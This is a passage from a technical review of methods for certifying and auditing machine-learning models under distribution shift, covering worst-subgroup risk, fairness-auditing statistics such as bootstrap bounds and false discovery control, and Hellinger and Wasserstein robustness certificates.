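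Li and colleagues focus on evaluation partly because, they say, traditional robust training does not scale to a dataset of this size. That is a fair description of the method in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, whose convex program has n² variables, which would be 5.9 billion here. The method's published tests were on much smaller problems, such as predicting wine quality and recidivism.

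The claim is wrong in general. One of their own four candidates, DenseNet IRM, was trained on this satellite image dataset with a robust training method. The *WILDS* researchers also trained group DRO models on it and on a larger collection of 269,038 online comments. Researchers still use the satellite images to test new robust training methods, as in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026).

Group DRO and IRM ran without difficulty but did not help, which is a better argument for evaluation. In the worst region, accuracy on later data was 30.8% with group DRO and 30.0% with IRM, compared with 32.3% with ERM. These differences are small, since repeated runs of the same method varied by about a point.

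However, the training groups were years, not regions, so this did not test whether group DRO can protect performance on African images. Regional groups might not have helped either, because the models already did well on African images from the training period. As explained earlier, group DRO can also do little once a network fits all its training data.

It did better on the task of detecting toxic online comments, where the worst-performing group was a minority in the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, though simply sampling toxic and harmless comments equally reached 69.2%.

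### Average accuracy as a rival guide

The simplest alternative to W_α is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) tested how well that accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. They trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to deep networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out values near 0 and 1.

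On many datasets the models fell close to a straight line. For 162 models on FMoW-WILDS, the line explained 98.4% of the variation, and models pretrained on ImageNet lay on the same line as models without pretraining. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ around a mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with parameters θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). Let the shift multiply the mean by a and the standard deviation by c, and also move the mean a distance b in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

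Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b(θ·Δ)/(cσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. The last term is then close to zero, which leaves a straight line with slope a/c. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about Δ, in which case a model can end up above the line.

This matches the satellite results. DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 both fell from 0.61 to 0.53, and DenseNet IRM fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so the order of these three did not change. CLIP WiSE-FT also started at 0.61 but fell only to 0.56. Validation accuracy was enough to rank the first three models, and W_α added information about CLIP WiSE-FT, which had different pretraining.

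Average accuracy poorly predicts performance under some other shifts. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumors in tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. When they added random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

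*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and many irrelevant features can together cause models that are more accurate on familiar data to be less accurate on new data.

A strong correlation can also be misleading. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the same analysis to tabular data converted into text embeddings, and warns of spurious predictions when models collapse, giving nearly every input the same answer. Accuracy also doesn't indicate every kind of robustness. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 image classifiers detected unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50, about 76%, and then declined slightly.

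Li and colleagues did not try W_α on Camelyon17, which would be a harder test than the satellite images because average accuracy is such a poor guide to choosing a model there.

### Other evidence on worst-case selection

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested a related idea on medical records, using named groups of patients. One approach was to train models in the ordinary way and select the one that did best on its worst group. This and other variants of ordinary training usually did better than DRO, but none consistently improved on a standard ERM model trained on all patients. Some groups had so few patients and medical events that the study may have missed real differences.

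Small groups cause the same problem on a WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs. *Chaos Is a LADDER* notes that a single mistake can determine the worst-location accuracy, because some cameras supplied only a handful of test images. Its group average therefore leaves out locations with fewer than 50 test images.

Later work on worst-case subpopulations has mostly had a different purpose. In the hospital study described earlier, for example, Subbaswamy and colleagues looked for the patients on whom a single model did worst. No published study appears to have repeated the satellite experiment on another dataset, by choosing among several models with W_α and then testing all of them on later data.

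## Which particular groups does the model fail?

W_α bounds the loss of every sufficiently large subpopulation, but it does not show who is in the worst one. A hospital that wants to warn its doctors or send some patients to a specialist needs to know which patients the model fails. To find out, an evaluator has to compare many groups, and some will look bad by chance.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 separate groups of 50 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. A group has five errors on average, but the chance of ten or more is 2.5%, so two or three of the 100 groups will typically have an observed error rate of at least 20%. The chance that at least one group has a rate of 22% or more is 61%, so an evaluator who reports only the worst group will probably report more than twice the true rate. In a fresh sample from that group, the expected rate would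 again be 10%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the evaluator tests each group at 0.05% and so flags only groups with at least 14 errors, an error rate of 28%. But a group with a true error rate of 20%, twice that of the others, would reach 14 errors only 11% of the time.

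### Flagging and certifying

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat the whole audit as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. For each group G they define the disparity

d(G) = E[ℓ(θ(X), Y) | G] − c,

where c is a benchmark such as the average loss over everyone. The evaluator sets a tolerated disparity. To flag a group is to claim that its disparity exceeds the tolerance, and to certify it is to claim that its disparity does not. If the data support neither claim, the group remains undecided.

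Certification requires an upper bound on the disparity of every group, and all the bounds have to be correct together. Cherian and Candès obtain them with the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n audit cases, allowing repeats.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity in this resample falls below the disparity in the original data, and multiply the difference by √p(G), where p(G) is the group's share of the data.
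3. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat these steps several hundred times, and let m be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

The upper bound for each group is its observed disparity plus m/√p(G). Because m comes from the largest deviation in any group, the evaluator can choose which group's bound to report after seeing all the results. When groups overlap, their estimates rise and fall together, so the method needs a smaller margin than Bonferroni.

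A group that makes up 4% of the data has a margin five times as wide as the whole population's. Below a minimum share that the evaluator sets, such as 1%, the margin grows much faster, quadrupling each time the group's share halves. Without this minimum, erratic estimates from tiny groups would make the bootstrap unreliable.

The guarantee is exact only in large samples. Cherian and Candès tested it on simulated data in which a linear model's predictions became less precise along a scale from 0 to 1. The groups were 55 intervals on that scale, and a group qualified for certification if its true mean squared error was below 0.5. They ran 200 trials at each sample size, with bounds meant to be jointly correct 90% of the time:

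| Audit cases | Trials with all bounds correct | Qualifying groups certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% |
| 200 | 81% | 27% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% |
| 800 | 88.5% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% |

With 200 cases, at least one bound was wrong in 19% of trials, nearly twice the intended 10%, though Cherian and Candès describe the shortfall in small samples as minimal. Small audits also certified few of the groups that should have been certified.

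For flags, they accept a weaker standard because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure and sets out its steps. The evaluator computes a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the group's disparity were exactly at the tolerance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 groups and a false discovery rate limit of 10%, the cutoff is 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the next, and so on up to 0.1. The evaluator finds the largest p-value within its cutoff and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. If ten groups have p-values of 0.01 or less, the procedure flags all ten, although Bonferroni at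 the same level might flag none of them.

Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They formed several dozen groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive was a person whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years. Earlier work had found a higher false-positive rate among African American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this disparity to younger African American defendants and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25, an age pattern that the comparison by race alone had not shown.

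A model may still fail a group that has not been flagged. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, give three readings of a lower confidence bound on a disparity. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a lower bound of 7 establishes a violation, a lower bound of 2 establishes a disparity that may or may not be tolerable, and a lower bound of 0 establishes nothing. None of these results shows that the model is acceptable, which would require an upper bound below 5. Tang and colleagues use "certification" to mean establishing a violation, the opposite of its meaning in Cherian and Candès. They also offer a more sensitive test for early warnings, which catches more violations near the tolerance but raises more false alarms.

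### Infinitely many groups

An evaluator may want bounds for every age range, or every combination of an age range and an income range. The bootstrap bounds extend to such an infinite collection of groups if the collection's VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every subset. For age ranges it is two, because no range can include the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between. Without some such limit, the collection would include the group made up of exactly the people the model gets wrong.

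Cherian and Candès also replace group membership, which is either 0 or 1, with a weight h(x) that can take any nonnegative value. The weights describe a new mix of cases in which some inputs are more common and others rarer. For a broad class of smooth weights, each bootstrap step only requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, not searching over weights.

In one example, Cherian and Candès audited prediction intervals that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. With 1,000 audit cases, they could guarantee that the intervals contain it at least 84.0% of the time for a mix of cases concentrated on three separate ranges of the input. This guarantee and those for all other mixes in the class hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. Cherian and Candès argue that the worst case over a large set of shifts is unlikely to resemble most real shifts. Their method instead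 lets a user check any particular shift in the class.

### Finding groups in one sample and testing them in another

Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit data when flagging groups from an infinite collection. The evaluator uses one part to find a few suspicious groups, for instance with a decision tree, and the other part to test them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) requires the same separation in audits of language models, where many tools now propose possible groups of failures.

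SHIFT, the diagnostic method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, uses such a split to compare a model's performance in two settings, such as two hospitals. Besides the minimum group size, the domain expert sets τ, the largest tolerable rise in loss. With P and Q again as the old and new distributions, and R_P and R_Q as the expected losses under their outcomes, the rise within a group A is

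E_Q[R_Q | A] − E_P[R_P | A] = E_Q[R_Q − R_P | A] + (E_Q[R_P | A] − E_P[R_P | A]).

The term E_Q[R_Q − R_P | A] measures the effect of changed outcomes for the same inputs, and the bracket measures the effect of a changed mix of inputs. For each effect, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that it is at most τ in every sufficiently large group.

To test for changed outcomes, SHIFT uses one part of the data to estimate R_P and R_Q, and selects the inputs where R_Q − R_P appears to be above τ. It then tests these inputs as a single group on the rest of the data. Because SHIFT tests only one group, it doesn't need to correct for the many others it could have chosen, but it can miss a real problem if it picks the wrong group. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected changed outcomes in a subgroup 56% of the time and a changed mix of inputs 94% of the time.

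When SHIFT finds an affected group, it looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate set of variables, it tests whether a change in those variables alone would explain the rise in loss to within τ in every group, and it lists the candidates it cannot rule out. With a small dataset, it may rule out few candidates, so the list is only a starting point for an expert.

In one case, researchers moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, which did not require changing the model, the test for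 a changed mix of inputs no longer found a significant drop in any group.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for groups that nobody had labeled. They studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They sorted 22,263 validation images into 15 clusters using image features from CLIP and the model's scores, then assigned 22,281 separate test images to the same clusters. They compared the test images in each cluster with all the other test images and applied a Bonferroni correction.

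Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 clusters and ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Across groups defined by ordinary attributes such as age, race and type of image, it ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the test images were not used to form the clusters.

The least accurate cluster consists of images that the model almost always calls positive. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in this cluster but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones, so its accuracy of 0.61 is almost exactly the share of these images that show an enlarged heart. A hospital can learn from this cluster that the model's confident positive calls are often wrong, but not which type of patient the model fails.

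Another cluster, associated with men who have a high body mass index, is more useful. The model found only about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the enlarged hearts there. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. A hospital could do this without changing the model, because assigning a new image to a cluster doesn't require knowing the diagnosis. For some other clusters, no recorded attribute explained what the images had in common.

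### What should a group be compared with?

Some audits of language models report a combination of identities as a special problem if it fares worse than each identity alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above a reference rating on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. If the effects simply add up, a Muslim woman's ratings differ from the reference on both measures, for a combined distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. This is larger than either effect alone, even though the two identities do not interact.

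Rahul and colleagues instead predict the ratings for each combination by adding the separate effects, then check how far the actual ratings depart from that prediction. To allow for chance, they build 2,000 artificial datasets that keep the separate effects but remove the interactions, and record the largest standardized departure in each. They flag a combination only if its departure exceeds 95% of these maxima. In a separate check on artificial data without interactions, this method wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 out of 738 combinations, while a common version of the usual criterion flagged 66.1.

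They then had 13 open language models fill in personality and health questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, their method flagged 3.0% of the combinations, or about 22 per model. The usual criterion flagged 7.1%, or about 52, and only about nine combinations appeared on both lists. The 3.0% is uncertain because only about half of the combinations their method flagged reappeared in a fresh sample. Most of the strongest ones, which paired gender identity with sexual orientation, did reappear.

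If the separate effects of religion and gender together push the error rate for Muslim women above the tolerated level, the model fails them whether or not those effects interact. The 66.1 flags were false as claims about interactions, but many of the flagged combinations were further from the average than either identity alone. Testing for interactions helps explain a disparity, but a buyer deciding whether to accept the model needs to know how large the disparity is.

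In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) used the FairLogue toolkit to compare observed disparities with those expected if group membership were random. They rebuilt two published models on data from All of Us, a large US health study. One predicts strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, and the other predicts bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants.

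The gap in stroke detection rates was 1.8 percentage points between races, 3.2 between men and women, and 9.4 among combinations of the two. Souligne and Subbian present larger gaps for combinations as evidence that single-attribute audits miss disparities. But the gap among combinations can't be smaller than the gap between races, because the rate for each race is an average of the rates for its men and women. Comparing disparities with those that random group membership would produce is more informative, and most were about that large. An exception was the bleeding models, where a measure of unfairness for negative predictions averaged between 0.14 and 0.315, above the tolerated 0.1.

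The data were also too sparse to show that the models perform equally well for all groups. Of the 3,970 people who took the antidepressant citalopram, 43 were Asian. At the overall bleeding rate of 5%, about two of them would have had a bleed, so the detection rate for Asian women or men could depend on a single person.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested models that classify gender from photographs of faces. They defined groups by combining demographic attributes with conditions such as lighting and image quality, then ranked the groups by accuracy without correcting for how many there were. On one dataset, a ResNet-50 model was right 92.3% of the time overall but only 65.9% in its worst group.

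The smallest group that could produce the second figure has 44 faces, 29 of them classified correctly. A 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 51% to 78%. Even so, if the group had the overall error rate, the probability of 15 or more errors would be less than one in a million, so a search through thousands of groups would be unlikely to produce this result by chance. The failure is probably real, but the figure probably exaggerates it somewhat because Aslam and colleagues selected the group for its low score.

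### When a group is too small to certify

An error rate of zero means little in a very small group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) compares a rate of zero among three people with the same rate among 100. If a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three cases and 3% for 100. Certifying an error rate of at most 6% takes at least 49 cases, even if the model gets all of them right. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups, the minimum rises to 123.

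Standard confidence intervals can make estimates for small groups look more certain than they are. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that these intervals contained the true value too rarely in very small groups, and that the power to detect differences fell sharply as groups became more specific. Evaluators can use methods designed for small samples, as the software package *meval* (2025) does for some measures in groups of 50 cases or fewer. These methods estimate the uncertainty more accurately, but they cannot make up for the lack of data.

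The best remedy is to label more cases from the group. The audit sample can overrepresent the group as long as the evaluator draws cases at random within each group and weights groups by their share of the population when calculating an overall average.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose cases and decide when to stop as results come in, which is useful if labels are expensive. The test resembles a series of bets against the claim that the model is accurate enough in every group above a minimum size. Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws each case at random from a group under suspicion. An error multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

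If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Six errors in 20 cases bring it to about 21.6, which is enough to reject the claim. The auditor can move from one group to another during the test, so a rejection shows that some group fails but may not identify which one. A stake that never reaches 20 certifies the model only if the auditor's search strategy would eventually find a failing group if one existed.

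With language models, an evaluator can sometimes create the missing cases. Rahul and colleagues had too few invented people to test 47 combinations of caste and class, so they wrote four versions of each of a set of individual descriptions, changing caste, class, both or neither. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. This method shows how a model responds to the labels, but measuring how often a diagnosis is wrong still requires real patients.

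An audit can also borrow information from similar groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian models for groups too small for the usual large-sample formulas. Pulling a small group's estimate toward the average of other groups makes it more stable, but the result then depends on how similar the groups are, which is partly what the audit is meant to find out.

An evaluator can also certify a larger group that contains the small one, but this protects the small group only weakly. If the small group makes up a quarter of the larger one, a 5% limit on the larger group's average allows up to 20% in the small group, by the earlier rule of dividing the average by the group's share. If that is too high, the hospital can have a doctor review the model's predictions for these patients until it has enough labeled cases.

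## What if the new data are not a reweighting of the old?

A bound on W_α covers new mixes of the cases in the audited population, provided that the model's loss on each kind of case, μ(Z), stays the same. If the company with the message-sorting model starts accepting phone call transcripts and the audited population contained none, no choice of α covers them. Lowering α toward zero raises W_α only to 0.50, the highest conditional risk in the old data, but the model could misclassify every transcript. The bound can also fail without any new kind of message. If the company renames its products, short English messages may become harder to sort, and their old error rate of 0.05 would no longer apply.

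To cover such changes, an evaluator has to widen the uncertainty set. This makes the bound looser or requires stronger assumptions about the model.

### Averaging over subgroup sizes

Combining W_α at several sizes gives a more flexible measure but does not reach new kinds of cases. Li and colleagues take a weighted average ∫ W_α dλ(α), where λ spreads the weight over different sizes. A company that puts half the weight on the whole population and half on the worst 5% gets 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.305. If it is unsure which weights to use, it can take the highest average over a set Λ of weightings:

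W_Λ = sup over λ in Λ of ∫ W_α dλ(α).

This family includes a large class of coherent risk measures. A risk measure reduces a range of possible losses to one number, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions. The risk of a weighted average of two sets of losses is never more than the same weighted average of their risks. If one model's loss is never higher than another's, its risk is not higher either. Adding a constant to every loss adds that constant to the risk, and multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. The ordinary average and W_α are both coherent.

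By a standard duality result, a coherent risk measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. Li and colleagues use this to connect W_Λ with distributional robustness in general. The representation works for measures that depend only on how often each level of risk occurs. W_α ranks cases only by their risk, so no combination of W_α values can give a group such as Finnish messages special protection that doesn't depend on its error rate.

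The distributions in these sets must also be dominated by P, meaning they give no probability to anything that has none under P. They all share the same function μ(Z). Even the most conservative W_Λ therefore leaves out the phone transcripts and the renamed products.

### Changing one decision at a time

Some changes in μ(Z) come from changes in the mix of a variable that Z leaves out. A model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may treat a doctor's order for a test as a sign of illness. In a hospital that tests nearly everyone, an order is a much weaker sign, so the model's loss changes for patients with identical inputs. If the evaluator adds disease status to Z, this becomes a change in proportions, with more healthy patients who have test orders.

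The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, which takes the same fraction of cases from every group whose share should stay fixed, can isolate such a change. Let B stand for the variables that stay fixed, such as age and disease status, and T for the decision that may change. The worst case is

sup over h of (1/α) E_P[h(B, T) μ(B, T)], with 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and E_P[h(B, T) | B] = α,

where h is the fraction of each kind of case to include. The dual formula has a separate cutoff for each value of B:

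min over η of E_P[ η(B) + (1/α)(μ(B, T) − η(B))₊ ].

The evaluator now has to estimate a whole function, η(B), as well as the conditional risk, and does so with the estimator whose debiasing Li and colleagues dispute. The method requires only the model's losses and a record of B and T.

Subbaswamy and colleagues estimated the worst-case accuracy of a random forest that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients, using 10,000 held-out patients. They fixed demographics and disease status and let test orders vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The ordering rate in the estimated worst-case subpopulation reached 23% when that subpopulation was 39% of the evaluation population. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its accuracy there roughly matched the estimated worst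 case for a subpopulation of that size.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subpopulation size. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time. The more useful finding may be that the model is most at risk in hospitals that test widely rather than selectively, since test orders became less correlated with sepsis as the worst-case subpopulations got smaller.

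In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object that it is hard to choose a plausible subpopulation size. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. If the subpopulation is smaller than 27% of all patients, the worst case can consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. That would represent a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, which no hospital would do.

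They instead describe the shift with a few numbers. In the example, the log-odds of being tested rise by δ₀ for healthy patients and by δ₁ for sick ones, and the evaluator limits the shift by requiring δ₀² + δ₁² ≤ λ². The original log-odds are −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones, so δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = −1 would bring both testing rates to 50%, and illness would no longer be associated with testing. A limit of λ = 1.4 just excludes this shift, which has size √2 ≈ 1.41.

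To find the worst shift, Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss by a quadratic function,

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and maximize that, which a computer can do efficiently. If testing becomes more common for everyone, g is the average covariance between loss and testing among similar patients. For example, suppose that doctors test half of the patients of a certain kind, and that the model's loss is 0.3 with a test and 0.1 without one. The covariance is 0.05, so raising the log-odds by 0.5 adds about 0.025 to the average loss of 0.2.

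The method needs access only to the model's losses, but the evaluator must name the variables that may shift and estimate how they depend on the others. Thams and colleagues tested it on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, letting 31 conditional probabilities vary, such as the probability that an older woman is bald. With λ = 2, the shifts it found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, close to the approximation's estimate of 86.3%. A direct search over reweighted losses took about 200 times as long and found less damaging shifts, which lowered accuracy to 88.9%. The search had estimated 82.1%, probably because it favored shifts where sampling noise inflated the loss.

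The approximation was slightly pessimistic in this test, but it isn't guaranteed to be, so it can be used for diagnosis but not certification. Thams and colleagues also prove that their shifted distributions contain exactly the same kinds of cases as the original. Like the conditional subpopulations, these distributions describe realistic changes more precisely, but they are still reweightings of the original.

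### A limit on the total amount of change

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, allow any change at all, including new inputs and changed outcomes, as long as the total is small. They measure it by the Hellinger distance, which for a list of possible cases with probabilities p and q is

H(P, Q)² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)² = 1 − Σ √(pq).

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. If the loss lies between 0 and M and has mean m and variance v under P, then for every Q within distance ρ,

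E_Q[ℓ] ≤ m + 2C√v + ρ²(2 − ρ²)[M − m − v/(M − m)], where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²).

For an error rate ε, M is 1, the variance is ε(1 − ε), and the bracketed expression simplifies to 1 − 2ε. The message model has ε = 0.11. At a radius of 0.1, C is 0.140 and the bound is 0.11 + 0.087 + 0.016 = 0.213.

The proof treats the square roots of the two distributions as vectors of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 − H², so limiting the distance limits the angle. For error rates, the bound can be written as sin²(a + b), where sin² a = ε and cos b = 1 − ρ². Here a is 19.4° and b is 8.1°, so the bound is sin² 27.5°, which is again 0.213. The bound holds until the two angles add up to 90°, where it reaches 1.

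The same formula shows how many unseen cases a radius allows. If a share s of the new data has no counterpart in the old, the distance is at least √(1 − √(1 − s)), so s can be at most ρ²(2 − ρ²). For the message model, the values are:

| Radius ρ | Largest possible share of unseen cases | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.48 |
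| 0.5 | 44% | 0.76 |

If phone transcripts make up 2% of the new messages and nothing else changes, a radius of 0.1 is just enough to cover them, even if the model gets every one wrong.

An experiment with colored digits shows how the Hellinger bound differs from W_α. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the digits 0 to 4, colored green, from the digits 5 to 9, colored red. It learned to rely on color and made no mistakes on such images, so W_α would be zero at every size. They then mixed in images with the colors reversed. If these images make up a share s of the mix and the classifier gets them all wrong, its error rate is s. The Hellinger bound with ε = 0 is ρ²(2 − ρ²), which also equals s. The measured error rates were close to this value.

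The method requires only a bounded loss and the model's losses on audit data, so a customer can apply it to a model behind an API. Weber and colleagues computed informative bounds, valid with 99% probability, for the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and for BERT on Yelp reviews. They then tested 100,000 new class mixes for an image dataset and for the reviews. The bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the observed results. The gap arises partly because random mixes rarely come near the worst case and partly because the bound also covers every other kind of shift of the same size.

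Bounding an error rate requires only a modest amount of data. The bound rises with the average error ε, so the evaluator can replace ε with its upper confidence limit. With 10,000 messages, the 95% limit is 0.115, which raises the bound at a radius of 0.1 only from 0.213 to 0.220.

This simplicity is also a serious weakness, because the bound then depends only on average accuracy, as does subgroup evaluation based on the full message and its correct topic. The Hellinger bound can guarantee a limit on the damage from a small unforeseen change, but it cannot help a buyer choose between equally accurate models.

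Restricting the set of distributions makes it more informative. Kang, Li and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, consider only distributions within the radius in which each label is equally common in every group defined by a sensitive attribute such as race. They call the highest loss over these distributions a fairness certificate. To compute it, they divide the data by group and label. If part i has probability pᵢ in the old data and qᵢ in the new, and its contents change by a distance ρᵢ, the radius limits the total change through

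Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)(1 − ρᵢ²) ≥ 1 − ρ².

When only the proportions can change, every ρᵢ is zero and the remaining problem is easy to solve. On six datasets, Kang and colleagues found that the certificate was tight in this case. It was looser, but still informative, when the contents could also change.

The certificate covers only distributions in which the groups have equal rates of positive labels, and a small radius may contain none. Suppose two groups of equal size have positive labels in 30% and 50% of cases. The nearest distribution with equal rates is at a distance of about 0.07, so no certificate exists below that radius. Above it, the certificate describes the model's performance on a hypothetical population with equal rates, which may differ from its performance on the unequal population it serves.

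### Letting inputs move

Hellinger distance ignores how similar two inputs are. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and every pixel becomes slightly brighter, no new image may exactly match an old one. The distance could then be 1, although the change is trivial to a radiologist. The Wasserstein distance handles this better. It is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where c(z, z₀) measures the size of the change from case z₀ to case z.

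Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the squared distance between inputs as the cost and do not allow the label to change. An altered image of a healthy lung still counts as healthy. The worst expected loss within a radius ρ is

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] }, where φ_γ(z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀) }.

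Here Z is a case, consisting of an input and its label, and γ is the penalty per unit of movement. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss after moving z₀ to z is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀). The average movement, measured by c, is at most ρ, so each γ gives an upper bound on the average loss, and the lowest of these bounds is exactly the worst-case average loss.

The difficult step is computing φ_γ, which requires finding the most damaging alteration of each input. If the model's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the input, a large enough penalty γ on altering the input makes the quantity to be maximized concave, so a simple uphill search will find its single peak. For networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates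 φ_γ, and the resulting certificate overstates the model's robustness.

They therefore trained networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. On a small synthetic problem, the certificate nearly equaled the measured worst-case loss around the level of robustness achieved by training. They also computed certificates for handwritten digits, where the concavity condition held for 98% of the training images. Their plots omit the term for sampling error, and they concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical applications.

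That term is large because the theorem covers every possible setting of the parameters at once, so it is much less of a problem for a frozen model. An evaluator who tests one fixed model on fresh data, with γ chosen in advance, only has to estimate the average of φ_γ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 cases give a 95% upper limit within about 0.012 of the observed average. The smoothness requirement is harder to avoid, because a customer cannot replace the ReLUs in a finished model, and an API that returns only answers does not supply the gradients for the search.

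A cruder bound avoids the search. Suppose moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the Lipschitz constant. If inputs keep their labels and move by an average distance of at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most ρL. With an average loss of 0.11, ρ = 0.05 and L = 2, the bound is 0.21. But valid values of L for deep networks can be enormous. If each of ten layers can at most double distances, multiplying the layers' constants gives L = 1,024, and the bound becomes about 51, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, but as Weber and colleagues note, computing it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The bound also doesn't apply to error rates, which have no Lipschitz constant because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 where the model's answer changes.

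*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bound of this form for a different case, where the mix of inputs changes but the outcomes for each input stay the same. The theorem is wrong as stated, because the proof compares the loss at two inputs as if both had the same outcomes. A model that predicts "no sepsis" for everyone is a counterexample. Its answer never changes, so L is zero, and the bound implies that its error cannot rise under any change in the mix of patients. But its error rises whenever the new patients have symptoms that make sepsis more likely. A correct bound must either assume that each input keeps its label when it is changed, as Sinha and colleagues do, or add a term for differences in outcomes.

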